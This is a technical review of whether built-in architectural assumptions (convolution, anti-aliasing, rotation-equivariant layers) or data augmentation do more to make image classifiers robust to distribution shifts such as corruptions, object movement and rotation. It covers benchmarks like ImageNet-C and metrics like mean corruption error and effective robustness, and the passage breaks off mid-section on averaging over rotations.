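# Architectural priors and data augmentation as sources of out-of-distribution robustness in image classifiers

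## What is being compared and how robustness is scored

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Engineers train it on a large collection of labelled photographs and then check its accuracy on other photographs from the same collection. This clean accuracy is usually higher than the classifier's accuracy in use, when it receives images that differ systematically from the training images. They may show fog, come from a cheap lens, or be drawings instead of photographs. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift, and they call accuracy on the shifted images out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

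Djolonga, Yung and colleagues give the usual formal statement of the problem in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*. A model is trained on images X and labels Y drawn from one distribution, P_train(X, Y), and tested on samples from another, P_test(X, Y), without adapting to the test data. Most of the test sets in this field are covariate shifts, meaning that the distribution of images changes but the probability of a label given an image does not. A photo of a dog keeps its label when it is blurred, so an ideal classifier would lose no accuracy.

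One common remedy is an architectural prior, or inductive bias, which is an assumption about images that designers build into the network's structure before training. The other is data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images without changing its structure. Both can produce the same behavior. For example, a classifier may recognize a cat anywhere in the frame because its layers process every position the same way, or because it was trained on cats in many positions.

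### Assumptions built into the network

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, and each unit in a fully connected layer has a separate weight for every one of them. In a convolutional layer, each unit takes its input from a small window. A window of 3 by 3 pixels in three colour channels, for example, needs only 27 weights. This restriction is called locality, and it is based on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. The layer also applies the same 27 weights at every position in the image. This is called weight sharing, and it is based on the assumption that an edge or a patch of fur means the same thing wherever it appears.

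Weight sharing makes a convolutional layer equivariant to translation, so if the image moves three pixels to the right, the layer's output moves with it. Other kinds of layers are equivariant to rotation. Equivariance is weaker than invariance, where the output would not change at all, and a whole convolutional network (CNN) is not perfectly equivariant. *Generalization to translation shifts* (Gunasekar, 2022) points out that non-linearities can break equivariance, as can strides, which skip positions to shrink the network's feature maps. "Anti-aliased" networks add a blur before each shrinking step, which restores some equivariance and gives them a slightly stronger prior than an ordinary CNN.

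A vision transformer (ViT) builds in fewer assumptions about images than a convolutional network. It cuts the image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-by-224-pixel image becomes 196 patches. One shared linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a code for the patch's position. Each attention layer then updates every patch's vector with a weighted average over all the patches, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. Even the first layer can therefore combine information from opposite corners of the image. The fixed patch grid and shared maps still impose some structure, but the design doesn't favour nearby patches over distant ones, so the network has to learn that preference from the data if it is useful.

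Early ViTs seemed to need a lot of data, overtaking CNNs after pretraining on 14 million images or more. Gunasekar recounts that later work reached competitive accuracy on much smaller datasets with heavy augmentation, which in one set of experiments made up for roughly a tenfold difference in dataset size. Augmentation partly replaced what convolution provides by design, so the two are worth comparing.

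### What augmentation does to an image and its label

Random cropping cuts a window out of the image at a random place, often with a random size and shape. A milder version for small images shifts the picture by a few pixels. Random flipping mirrors the image left to right half the time. RandAugment draws a few operations at random from a fixed list that includes rotation, shear, contrast and brightness, and applies them one after another at a chosen strength. All three methods keep the original label on the assumption that it still fits, but a crop of an image labeled "dog" may leave out the dog.

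Mixup and CutMix change the label too. Mixup blends two training images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

With λ = 0.7, Mixup blends a dog image and a cat image into one image labelled 70% dog and 30% cat. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image over the other and sets the label by area, so a cat patch covering 30% of the dog image produces the same label. Neither operation resembles what a camera does. Both stop the network from relying entirely on one small region or memorising individual images, and it is hard to think of a layer that would have the same effect.

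### The argument for each remedy

The argument for a built-in prior is that it holds on every input, including images unlike any in the training set, and needs no extra data. Adly (2026) explains the reasoning in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*. If the correct label never changes under a group of n transformations, a network that averages its output over all n versions of an input treats them as a single example, and theory predicts that it needs about 1/n as many samples. Adly tested this with networks of identical size on an artificial task, classifying points on a ring whose label alternates with the angle. The measured saving agreed with the theory in direction and rough size, but the more conservative of the two confidence intervals included zero, and Adly calls the study exploratory.

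Two of Adly's controls are more informative than the headline rate. A network that averaged over rotations by the wrong angle did worse than a network with no constraint, so a prior that does not fit the task hurts performance. An ordinary network trained on rotated copies matched the built-in model exactly when it also averaged its predictions over rotated copies at test time. On that task, the built-in model's advantage over plain augmentation came from averaging at test time, which is possible with either an architectural prior or augmentation.

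*Benefit of Structured Representations* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) compared an ordinary CNN with a version that had quarter-turn rotations built in, using real photographs. The version with built-in rotations did much better on small datasets, but its lead shrank steadily as the training set grew. A line fitted to that lead reaches zero at about 267,000 images.

Augmentation is convenient because it requires no change to the architecture, and any image alteration that can be programmed can be used in training. A built-in symmetry, as *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) notes, needs a mathematical model of the transformation, which may not exist, and generally takes more computation at inference. No exact layer exists for fog or oil paint, for example. Even when the transformation can be modelled, *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models*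 (2026) cites findings that enforcing a symmetry can hurt performance or make training harder. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes a recent shift in symmetry research from specialised networks to learning symmetries from augmented data.

Augmentation does not guarantee that a network which behaves well on altered training images will also do so on images far from them. Gunasekar calls augmentation weak supervision, limited by the biases of the training samples. Augmentation and architectural priors both discard useful information if they impose rotation symmetry where orientation matters, as it does in telling a 6 from a 9. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves that equivariant networks trained by gradient descent learn the same solution from the original dataset as from a fully augmented one.

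### The test sets

Nearly all the experiments use ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images. Six other test sets use ImageNet's labels with different images.

| Test set | Where the images come from | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Validation photographs, artificially degraded | Noise, blur, weather effects, digital artefacts |
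| Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet photographs repainted by a style-transfer network | Local texture; the outline survives |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys, embroidery, cartoons and other renditions | Medium, texture and style |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches of the ImageNet classes | Most colour and texture disappears |
| ImageNet-A | Unmodified images from the web that a ResNet-50 got wrong | Choice of hard cases |
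| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, gathered by ImageNet's own procedure | Small, unintended differences in collection |

ImageNet-C is the most widely used robustness test set. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 types of corruption at five severities each, for 75 versions in all. They saved the results as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even the images meant to show only noise contain slight compression damage. Researchers use Stylized-ImageNet for training as well as testing.

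Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images covering 200 ImageNet classes. It is a real shift for a model trained only on ImageNet, because ImageNet's original annotators were told to take only photographs, not paintings or drawings. The shift in ImageNetV2 is subtler. Its makers tried to repeat ImageNet's original collection process, but accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points across many architectures. Hendrycks and colleagues also report a later estimate that correcting for statistical bias in how the new set was assembled cuts the drop to 3.6 points.

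ImageNet-A needs the most care in this comparison. Its makers kept only images that a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer CNN, had misclassified. Djolonga and colleagues describe this as a strong selection bias that depends on the model. A transformer that beats a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A may be more robust, or it may simply make different mistakes from the network used to select the images.

### Mean corruption error

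Corruptions differ in difficulty, and a plain average of error rates would let the hardest ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, and average the ratios. With E for the error rate, c for the corruption and s for the severity, the mean corruption error of a model f is

$$\text{mCE}(f) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

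usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's average error over the five severities as 88.6% for Gaussian noise and 56.5% for changes in brightness, two of the fifteen corruptions. A ResNet-50 is wrong about 70.9% of the time under the noise and 32.2% under the brightness changes. Dividing its error rates by AlexNet's gives 80% and 57%. If these were the only corruptions, the ResNet-50's mCE would be the average of the two, 68.5%. Over all fifteen, it is 76.7%.

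ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but it is also much better on clean ones, with an error of 23.9% against 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative mCE accounts for this by subtracting each model's clean error from its error on corrupted images before dividing ResNet-50's result by AlexNet's. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises by 47.0 points and AlexNet's by 45.1, a ratio of 104%. Across all the corruptions, ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the CNNs of those years had become more accurate but hardly any more robust.

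### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned this worry into a measure. They plotted clean accuracy against accuracy on a shifted test set for 78 standard models, meaning models trained on ImageNet with no special attempt at robustness. On ImageNetV2 the points fall almost exactly on a line. Call the shifted accuracy that the line predicts β. The effective robustness of a model is how far it sits above the prediction:

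$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on clean images and 75% on shifted ones, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model's OOD accuracy is one point higher. But suppose, using invented baselines, that standard models with 80% clean accuracy usually reach 70% on the shifted images, and those with 90% usually reach 80%. Relative to these baselines, the first model's effective robustness is +5 points and the second's is −4.

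Taori and colleagues fit the line after a logit transform, ln(p/(1−p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, so a step from 90% to 95% counts for nearly four times as much as one from 50% to 55%. The standard models used for the fit ran from AlexNet to EfficientNet and were all convolutional, and they warn that on other shifts the baseline may depend on architecture. A transformer's effective robustness against this line is therefore its robustness beyond what a CNN of the same clean accuracy would show.

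A method can have a high ρ and still reduce OOD accuracy if it lowers clean accuracy enough. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, τ, which is the change in OOD accuracy when a method is applied to a given model. On a test of neighbouring video frames, networks trained on images perturbed to fool them had an average ρ of +6.7 points across the testbed, but the ResNet-50s among them had an average τ of −8.5 points. These ResNet-50s did better on the test than their reduced clean accuracy predicted, but still worse than the networks they started from.

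The same study has figures for a ResNet-50 with each of the two remedies. The augmented version used AugMix, which mixes several randomly altered copies of an image.

| ResNet-50 version | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under corruption | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 |
| Anti-aliased (strongest blur) | 77.0% | 43.5% | −0.5 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.5 |

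On artificially corrupted images, the network trained with data augmentation beats the standard network by 9.2 points, while the anti-aliased network beats it by 1.9. On the new photographs of ImageNetV2, neither network does better than its accuracy on the original ImageNet test set would predict. Researchers disagree about whether this holds for natural shifts in general.

### Designs for separating the two causes

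Figures like these come from finished models that different groups trained in different ways. Attributing a gap between models to architecture or augmentation requires a study designed to separate the two, and researchers have used four such designs.

The simplest comparison varies one factor and holds the rest fixed. Hendrycks and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 with an error of 63.9% on ImageNet-R. Adding a self-attention module lowered the error only to 63.2%, while training with AugMix lowered it to 58.9%. These results are easy to interpret, but they only describe changes to a ResNet-50. A CNN with a small attention module is very different from a vision transformer, and AugMix might help a transformer more or less than it helps a ResNet-50.

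A factorial design trains every combination of architecture and augmentation, which shows how the two interact. Gunasekar crossed five architectures, from an anti-aliased CNN to a network with no convolution or attention, with four levels of augmentation. If random cropping added 2 points to a CNN and 15 to a ViT, the CNN's lead would shrink by 13 points once both trained on crops, so no single figure could describe what convolution is worth. Training every combination takes a lot of computation. Gunasekar trained each model for 1,600 epochs (passes through the training set), took the median of three runs, and used small-image datasets because full ImageNet would have required too much computation.

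Where a full grid is impractical, researchers can align two recipes step by step. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier studies had compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters to a ViT with about 86 million, using different training data, numbers of epochs and augmentation. They instead compared the ResNet-50 to DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, and trained both networks for 100 epochs. Clean accuracy was 76.9% for the ResNet and 76.8% for the transformer. Matching the networks this way removes the largest confounders at the outset, and researchers can then change the remaining differences in recipe one at a time.

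The last design is a regression over many existing models, such as the 204 in Taori and colleagues' testbed. It takes little effort for the number of models it covers, and it is good at exposing claims that rest on a single network that happened to do well. But it is observational, so the training recipes are whatever each model's developers chose. If transformers are nearly always trained with Mixup and older CNNs rarely are, no regression can fully separate the effect of architecture from the effect of Mixup.

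### What else can move the score

Model size and clean accuracy are the obvious confounders. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with the deeper ResNet-152, ImageNet-R error fell to 58.7%, about as much as it fell with AugMix.

The optimizer is harder to control for, because a training recipe that suits one architecture can cripple the other, so using the same recipe for both isn't necessarily fair. CNNs usually train with stochastic gradient descent and transformers with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter. When Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S on adversarially perturbed images, switching DeiT-S to the CNN recipe lowered its clean accuracy by 6.6 points, and switching the ResNet-50 to AdamW made its training collapse. Training length is also hard to control for, because the best length can depend on the amount of data. Djolonga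 and colleagues trained a large ResNet for every pairing of dataset size and schedule, and found that the longest schedule did worse than a medium one unless the network had the full dataset of 13 million images. They also found that changing only the resolution of the test images could recover some of the lost accuracy.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) showed in *LAION-C* that large web collections already contain blurred, noisy and compressed pictures much like those in ImageNet-C. For a model pretrained on such a collection, most of these corruptions are no longer out of distribution, so a high score may reflect exposure to similar images rather than robustness.

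Augmentation can do the same thing on a smaller scale. RandAugment's usual list includes brightness and contrast, which are also ImageNet-C corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow cropping, mirroring and distortions outside the benchmark, but they discourage training on the test corruptions and ask anyone who does so to declare it. The resulting gain can be narrow. In Taori and colleagues' testbed, a model trained on images with altered colour saturation lost 1 point of accuracy when the test images had altered saturation, while a baseline model lost 12. On neighbouring video frames, it lost 18 points and the baseline lost 19.

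## Images in which the object has moved

A change in the object's position is the simplest shift on which to compare architectural priors with data augmentation, because convolution and random cropping are both designed to handle it. Even together, they do not make a classifier insensitive to position. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) shrank ImageNet pictures, placed them on a black background and then moved them by one pixel. People cannot see the difference, but some CNNs trained on random crops changed their label for nearly 30% of the pictures.

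### How downsampling breaks shift invariance

The network's strides are the main reason its output can change when an object moves. Each stride usually keeps only every second value of a feature map in each direction. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) shows the effect on the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

Max-pooling, a common way of shrinking a feature map, keeps the larger value in each pair of neighbours. Given the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, a window of width two first slides along it and records the maximum at every position, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 if the signal wraps around at the end. The layer then discards every second value, leaving 0, 1, 0, 1. When the input moves by one place, the sliding maximum moves with it, but the discarding step changes the output because the layer now keeps the other four values, 1, 1, 1, 1.

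Aliasing occurs when samples taken too far apart turn fine detail into a false coarse pattern, as when a wheel on film seems to spin backwards. Anti-aliased networks use Zhang's BlurPool layer, which blurs feature maps before they are subsampled. With weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the blur replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours.

| | Values before discarding | Kept | Kept after a one-place shift |
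|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum only | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Maximum, then blur | 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75 | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

The blurred outputs still differ, but by much less. Many CNNs finish by averaging each feature map over all positions. In this example, the shift changes that average from 0.5 to 1 without the blur, but leaves it at 0.75 with the blur.

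A network with strides behaves identically when the image moves by a multiple of the network's total downsampling factor. For InceptionResNetV2, a large CNN that Azulay and Weiss tested, that factor is 60, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

Blurring does not fully solve the problem, because the layers between the shrinking steps are non-linear. Azulay and Weiss give an example with two signals that each contain a single 1, one place apart. A stronger blur, followed by discarding every second value, turns the signals into 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, so their averages are still equal. But a non-linearity that sets everything below 5 to zero turns them into 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 6, 0, 0, whose averages differ. In their black-background test, anti-aliased ImageNet networks still changed their label about 15% of the time.

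Two other designs avoid the problem. Azulay and Weiss trained a small CNN with no downsampling. It was perfectly invariant and about as accurate as the ordinary version, at roughly 80% on small images, but it would need far too much computation on large ones. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, keep the downsampling but choose which values to keep based on the content. In Zhang's example, their layer would compare 0, 1, 0, 1 with 1, 1, 1, 1 and keep the second set because its values are larger, wherever the signal started.

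### Blurring and augmentation as substitutes

Zhang measured consistency, the share of images that get the same label after two different random shifts. On ImageNet, the strongest blur filter raised a ResNet-50's consistency by 2.1 points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6. Clean accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the filter, even though blurring removes information.

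Zhang's experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, provides more evidence on how the filter compares with augmentation. Zhang trained VGG, an older CNN with five max-pooling layers, with and without the filter, and trained each version with and without shifted copies of the images.

| VGG on CIFAR-10 | Consistency | Accuracy on randomly shifted images |
|---|---|---|
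| Neither | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Strongest blur only | 98.1% | 93.0% |
| Shift augmentation only | 96.6% | 93.8% |
| Both | 98.8% | 93.2% |

The blur adds 10 points of consistency to a network trained without shifts and 2.2 points to one trained with them, so the benefits of blurring and shift augmentation largely overlap. The blurred network gives the same answer more often, but the augmented network is slightly more accurate. Zhang used shifts that wrap around, so that pixels leaving on one side return on the other. This isolates the effect of downsampling, but moving a camera doesn't shift an image this way.

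### A canvas with room to move

Gunasekar studied the same question in networks without a convolutional prior. Moving a photograph within its frame normally pushes part of it out of view, and the missing part could itself lower accuracy. Gunasekar therefore placed each 32-by-32 CIFAR image in the middle of a 48-by-48 canvas, with a border in the dataset's average colour, and trained every network on these canvases. At test time the image could sit up to 8 pixels from the centre in each direction. Gunasekar measured accuracy separately at each of the 17 by 17 possible positions, and the whole image was visible in all of them. Azulay and Weiss had shrunk and padded only their test pictures, so their 30% figure combines the effect of the shift with that of an unfamiliar size and background.

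Three of the five architectures are versions of ResNet-18, a small CNN. One uses batch normalization, which rescales features using averages stored during training. Another uses group normalization, which computes the averages from each image, and the third has Zhang's anti-aliasing layers. The other two architectures are CaiT, a vision transformer, and ResMLP, which mixes information between patches through fully connected layers. The basic augmentation pipeline consists of flips and random crops that move the image by at most 4 pixels. The full pipeline adds RandAugment, random erasing of rectangles, and Mixup with some CutMix. A third pipeline is the full one without everything that shifts or shears the image.

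Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the test image in the centre, was as follows.

| Network | No augmentation | Crops and flips | Full, without translation | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, batch norm | 90.85% | 96.10% | 96.35% | 97.74% |
| ResNet-18, group norm | 91.48% | 95.96% | 96.06% | 98.03% |
| ResNet-18, anti-aliased | 92.55% | 95.63% | 96.98% | 97.77% |
| CaiT | 77.58% | 87.69% | 95.09% | 97.25% |
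| ResMLP | 79.99% | 87.73% | 91.90% | 96.03% |

Without augmentation, the batch-norm ResNet's accuracy falls from 90.85% with the object at the centre to 81.82% at its worst position. The group-norm version falls only from 91.48% to 87.97%, so part of the loss that earlier work attributed to strides may come from stale batch-norm averages. Anti-aliasing reduces the loss further but does not eliminate it. CaiT and ResMLP lose as much as 30 to 50%, and even a shift of one or two pixels greatly reduces their accuracy. The convolutional prior therefore makes a network much more robust to shifts when nothing else teaches it about position.

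Training with crops and flips almost eliminates the CNNs' loss of accuracy on shifted images. The group-norm ResNet's accuracy stays between 95.63% and 95.96% across the whole grid of shifts, which extends to 8 pixels, although the crops never moved a training image by more than 4. Gunasekar calls this meta-generalization. Crops that moved images by a single pixel were enough to make the CNNs nearly perfectly robust, while CaiT and ResMLP kept improving with larger shifts.

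The strides in ResNet-18 may explain why crops of just one pixel have such a large effect. Gunasekar enlarged the canvases to 224 pixels, so one pixel of the original image spans about 4.7 pixels of the network's input. This version of ResNet-18 shrinks its feature maps by a factor of 16, so its response to a shifted object should repeat about every 3.4 original pixels, apart from effects at the border. Crops of one pixel in either direction cover most of that cycle. CaiT's response does not repeat in this way, because its position codes make even a shift by a whole patch a new input.

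With the full pipeline, all five networks have similar clean accuracy and robustness. ResMLP is one to two points less accurate than the others when the object is centred, and the gap starts to widen once the horizontal and vertical shifts add up to more than 10 to 12 pixels.

### Augmentation without translation

Removing translations from the augmentation pipeline tests whether augmentation improves the network in general, and so makes it more robust to movement, or makes it robust only to the kinds of changes the augmentation includes.

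RandAugment, erasing and Mixup raised CaiT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.58% to 95.09%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, its accuracy rose from 43.43% to 77.74%, above the 74.56% of the batch-norm ResNet trained the same way. Yet neither CaiT nor ResMLP became much more robust to movement. A large gain in clean accuracy therefore does not show that a network has learned to ignore position, and using a variety of augmentations does not make up for leaving out the relevant one.

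The CNNs did become robust on CIFAR-10 with this pipeline. The effect was not consistent across datasets, and Gunasekar warns that it may be spurious. If it is real, it would fit the idea that a network whose structure already handles most of the shift needs only training that generally encourages smoother features.

Azulay and Weiss found even narrower transfer. They trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, augmenting the data either by shrinking the image and moving it on a black background or by enlarging and cropping it. Each augmentation helped mainly within the range of sizes it had covered in training. On ImageNet, too, one-pixel shifts almost never changed the predicted label of pictures that closely resembled training images, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones. They argue that because photographers tend to centre their subject at a standard size, a network can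 fit the training set while learning invariance only for such pictures.

These results need not contradict meta-generalization, because the two studies tested different changes. Gunasekar's test images are unfamiliar only in the object's position, and the learned robustness extends to larger displacements than those in training. Azulay and Weiss also changed the size and composition of the image, and the robustness did not extend far under those changes.

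### Whether augmentation matches the prior

Gunasekar concludes that augmentation can give a network the right bias as effectively as architecture does, or more so. The CIFAR figures support this in one sense. Adding crops to the group-norm ResNet gives a worst-case accuracy of 95.63%, which is higher than any unaugmented network reaches even with the object centred. A transformer with the full augmentation pipeline also comes within a percentage point of the CNNs.

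But the conditions favoured augmentation. The crops shift the training images in the same way as the test does, only by less, and such a match is rarely possible when nobody knows in advance how the test images will differ. Training was also very long for such small images. Flips and crops of up to 4 pixels produce 162 versions of each picture, so a network trains on each version about ten times over 1,600 epochs. In the 100 epochs that Bai and colleagues used on ImageNet, it could not train on every version even once.

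The architectural prior also reduced the amount of augmentation needed, since CNNs needed only a one-pixel crop where the other networks needed the full pipeline. Gunasekar found a similar difference on TinyImageNet, with 64-by-64 images and shifts of up to 16 pixels in each direction. CNNs trained with crops of at most 4 pixels were robust over the whole range. With the full pipeline, CaiT began to fail when the horizontal and vertical shifts added up to more than about 20 pixels, and ResMLP at about 14.

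Average accuracy doesn't measure how often the predicted label changes when the object moves. A network that is 96% accurate at each of two positions may give different labels for up to 8% of the images, if its errors fall on different ones. Gunasekar chose the average deliberately, because a network that learned a separate cat detector for every position would be inefficient but would still recognise cats. But when a camera shakes, it also matters whether the label stays the same from frame to frame.

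### Larger photographs and larger models

Gunasekar suggested that with very large datasets robustness might come from the data alone. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) gives this some support. It surveyed 410 pretrained ImageNet classifiers and measured how fast each model's output changes as the image begins to move. The outputs of more accurate models changed less, and there was no significant difference between CNNs, transformers and fully connected networks of equal accuracy. Adding BlurPool to a ResNet-50 made its output change less, but larger models, more data or a modern training recipe often helped as much or more.

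The survey is observational, so it cannot isolate the effect of each part of a training recipe. Its best example is a ResNeXt-50 that improved under a recipe with Mixup and CutMix. Because that model is a CNN, its improvement does not contradict Gunasekar's finding that such methods do little for a transformer's robustness to movement. Gruver and colleagues also found that the models were less stable on test images than on training images, and even less stable on medical images. The gap was about the same for CNNs and transformers. Augmentation also affects the internal features. In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with and without small shifts, rotations and changes of scale. The augmented network scored higher in its deep layers on both equivariance (0.62 against 0.45) and invariance (0.41 against 0.28). But augmentation does not guarantee such effects,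 as Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) point out in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*.

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) directly tested the suggestion about scale, using shifts like those produced when a camera turns slightly. They cut a 224-pixel window out of a 256-pixel image and moved the window, which removed a strip of the scene at one edge and added a new strip at the opposite edge. A model passes on an image only if no allowed shift changes its label.

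| Model | Clean accuracy | Label never changes, shift size 1 pixel | Label never changes, shift size 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 86.5% | 69.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L, a large modern CNN | 83.5% | 94.4% | 85.7% |
| DINOv2, a transformer with large-scale pretraining | 84.1% | 93.5% | 84.2% |
| Alias-free CNN | 74.9% | 97.3% | 87.7% |

Scale helps, since both large models are much more stable than the ResNet-50, but one-pixel shifts still change 6 to 7% of their predicted labels. The alias-free CNN, which filters around its non-linearities as well as before its strides, is the most stable despite having the lowest clean accuracy. Its stability is guaranteed only for shifts that wrap around the image, so realistic movement still changes some of its predictions. The sample of 1,000 images was too small to rank ConvNeXt-L against DINOv2.

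Shifman and Weiss also got most of the benefit without changing the architecture or the training. Their method scores every possible crop of a test image by a fixed rule and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the classifier. After a small shift, the same crop usually scores highest again, so the classifier receives the same pixels. With a rule based on a random filter, DINOv2's figure for one-pixel shifts rose to 98.7%, while its clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points.

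### Building shift invariance into newer networks

In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) modified VGG-16, whose last layers have a separate weight for every position, by averaging the feature maps over all positions. On 160 ImageNet classes, with shifts of up to 50 pixels, this reduced the average loss of accuracy relative to the centred image from 9 points to 5. Accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, still varied with the shift, peaking at multiples of the pooling size, as expected from the argument about strides. They conclude that architecture is a better route to robustness than augmentation, but their results cannot settle that question because they report no augmented network for comparison.

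*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) provides a better test because it changes a transformer's architecture while keeping almost all of the training recipe the same. The original model, XCiT, computes its attention weights from sums over all positions, and these sums do not change when the picture moves. Michaeli and Soudry removed XCiT's positional encodings and added filtering around its downsampling steps and non-linearities. Both versions were trained on ImageNet for 400 epochs with XCiT's usual recipe, except that the alias-free version used smaller batches.

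The small version of the ordinary XCiT classified 82.0% of the test images correctly, but only 70.9% at all 169 whole-pixel positions within 6 pixels of the centre. For the alias-free version, the figures were 81.8% and 81.3%. With a smaller model, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9% for the ordinary network and from 70.5% to 69.9% for the alias-free one. This measure is much stricter than Gunasekar's average because an image counts as a failure if it is misclassified at even one position. By this measure, a modern training recipe clearly did not replace built-in tolerance to shifts.

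The alias-free network was almost perfectly stable under those shifts, which wrapped around. It was less stable under realistic crops and sub-pixel movements, but still did better than the ordinary XCiT and three other transformers. A version with Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive downsampling never changed an image's label under whole-pixel wrap-around shifts, but changed the labels of 6% of images under random half-pixel shifts.

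The extra stability required longer training, mostly because of the repeated filtering. Michaeli and Soudry needed 487 hours on eight graphics processors to train the small alias-free model, compared with 69 hours for the ordinary one.

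## Rotated images and networks with rotation built in

A convolutional network's weight sharing covers changes of position but not rotation. A filter for vertical edges barely responds to horizontal ones, so an ordinary network has to learn a second filter for those. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, extended weight sharing from positions to orientations. Rotation is therefore another shift that engineers can handle either in the architecture or with augmentation.

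### One filter in four orientations

A group is a set of transformations in which applying any two in sequence gives another member of the set, and every member has an inverse in the set. The rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group. Most of the experiments use this group because its rotations only rearrange the pixels of a square image, so they need no interpolation.

A group-equivariant layer stores one filter and applies it in all four orientations. Luu, Luu and Thang (2026), in *GC-LIF*, write the first layer of such a network in a form that, for a single colour channel, reduces to

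$$(\text{Lift}\,x)[h,p] = \sum_{q} K_h(q)\,x(p+q)$$

Here x is the image, p is a position in it, and q runs over the filter's window. K_h is the filter K after h quarter turns, with h from 0 to 3. The layer produces four feature maps, one per orientation, from a single set of weights.

A 2-by-2-pixel filter can have +1 in its left column and −1 in its right column. The table gives this filter's response in each orientation to a 2-by-2 image with a bright half (value 1) and a dark half (value 0), before and after a counterclockwise quarter turn of the image.

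| Image | Filter at 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left half bright | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| After a quarter turn, bottom half bright | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The rotated image gives the same four numbers, each moved one place along. With a larger image, each feature map also rotates by 90° as it moves to the next place. An ordinary CNN could learn four rotated copies of a filter and behave the same way, as Cohen and Welling point out, but its structure doesn't guarantee that it will.

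In later layers, the input already consists of four orientation maps. The weights there depend only on the difference between the orientation of the input map and that of the output map. Hölzl and colleagues write this step as

$$y[r_{\text{out}}] = \sum_{r_{\text{in}}=0}^{3} W\big[(r_{\text{in}}-r_{\text{out}}) \bmod 4\big]\,x[r_{\text{in}}]$$

For example, a unit that detects a corner might combine two edges a quarter turn apart. Because the weights depend only on the difference in orientation, the layer detects the corner in all four orientations. Non-linearities that act on each value separately preserve equivariance. Biases and batch normalization do too, provided the four orientations share parameters.

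At the end, the network averages these features over the four orientations, or takes their maximum, to get an invariant label. The maximum in the table is 2 for both images. Cohen and Welling advise against doing this early, because a network with invariant features cannot detect whether the parts of an object are in the right arrangement. For angles other than quarter turns, the layer has to resample its filter on the pixel grid, so equivariance is only approximate.

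### Averaging over rotations and training on them

There is also a way to make any network f exactly invariant without changing its layers. If R is a quarter turn, the network can process all four rotations of an input and average the outputs:

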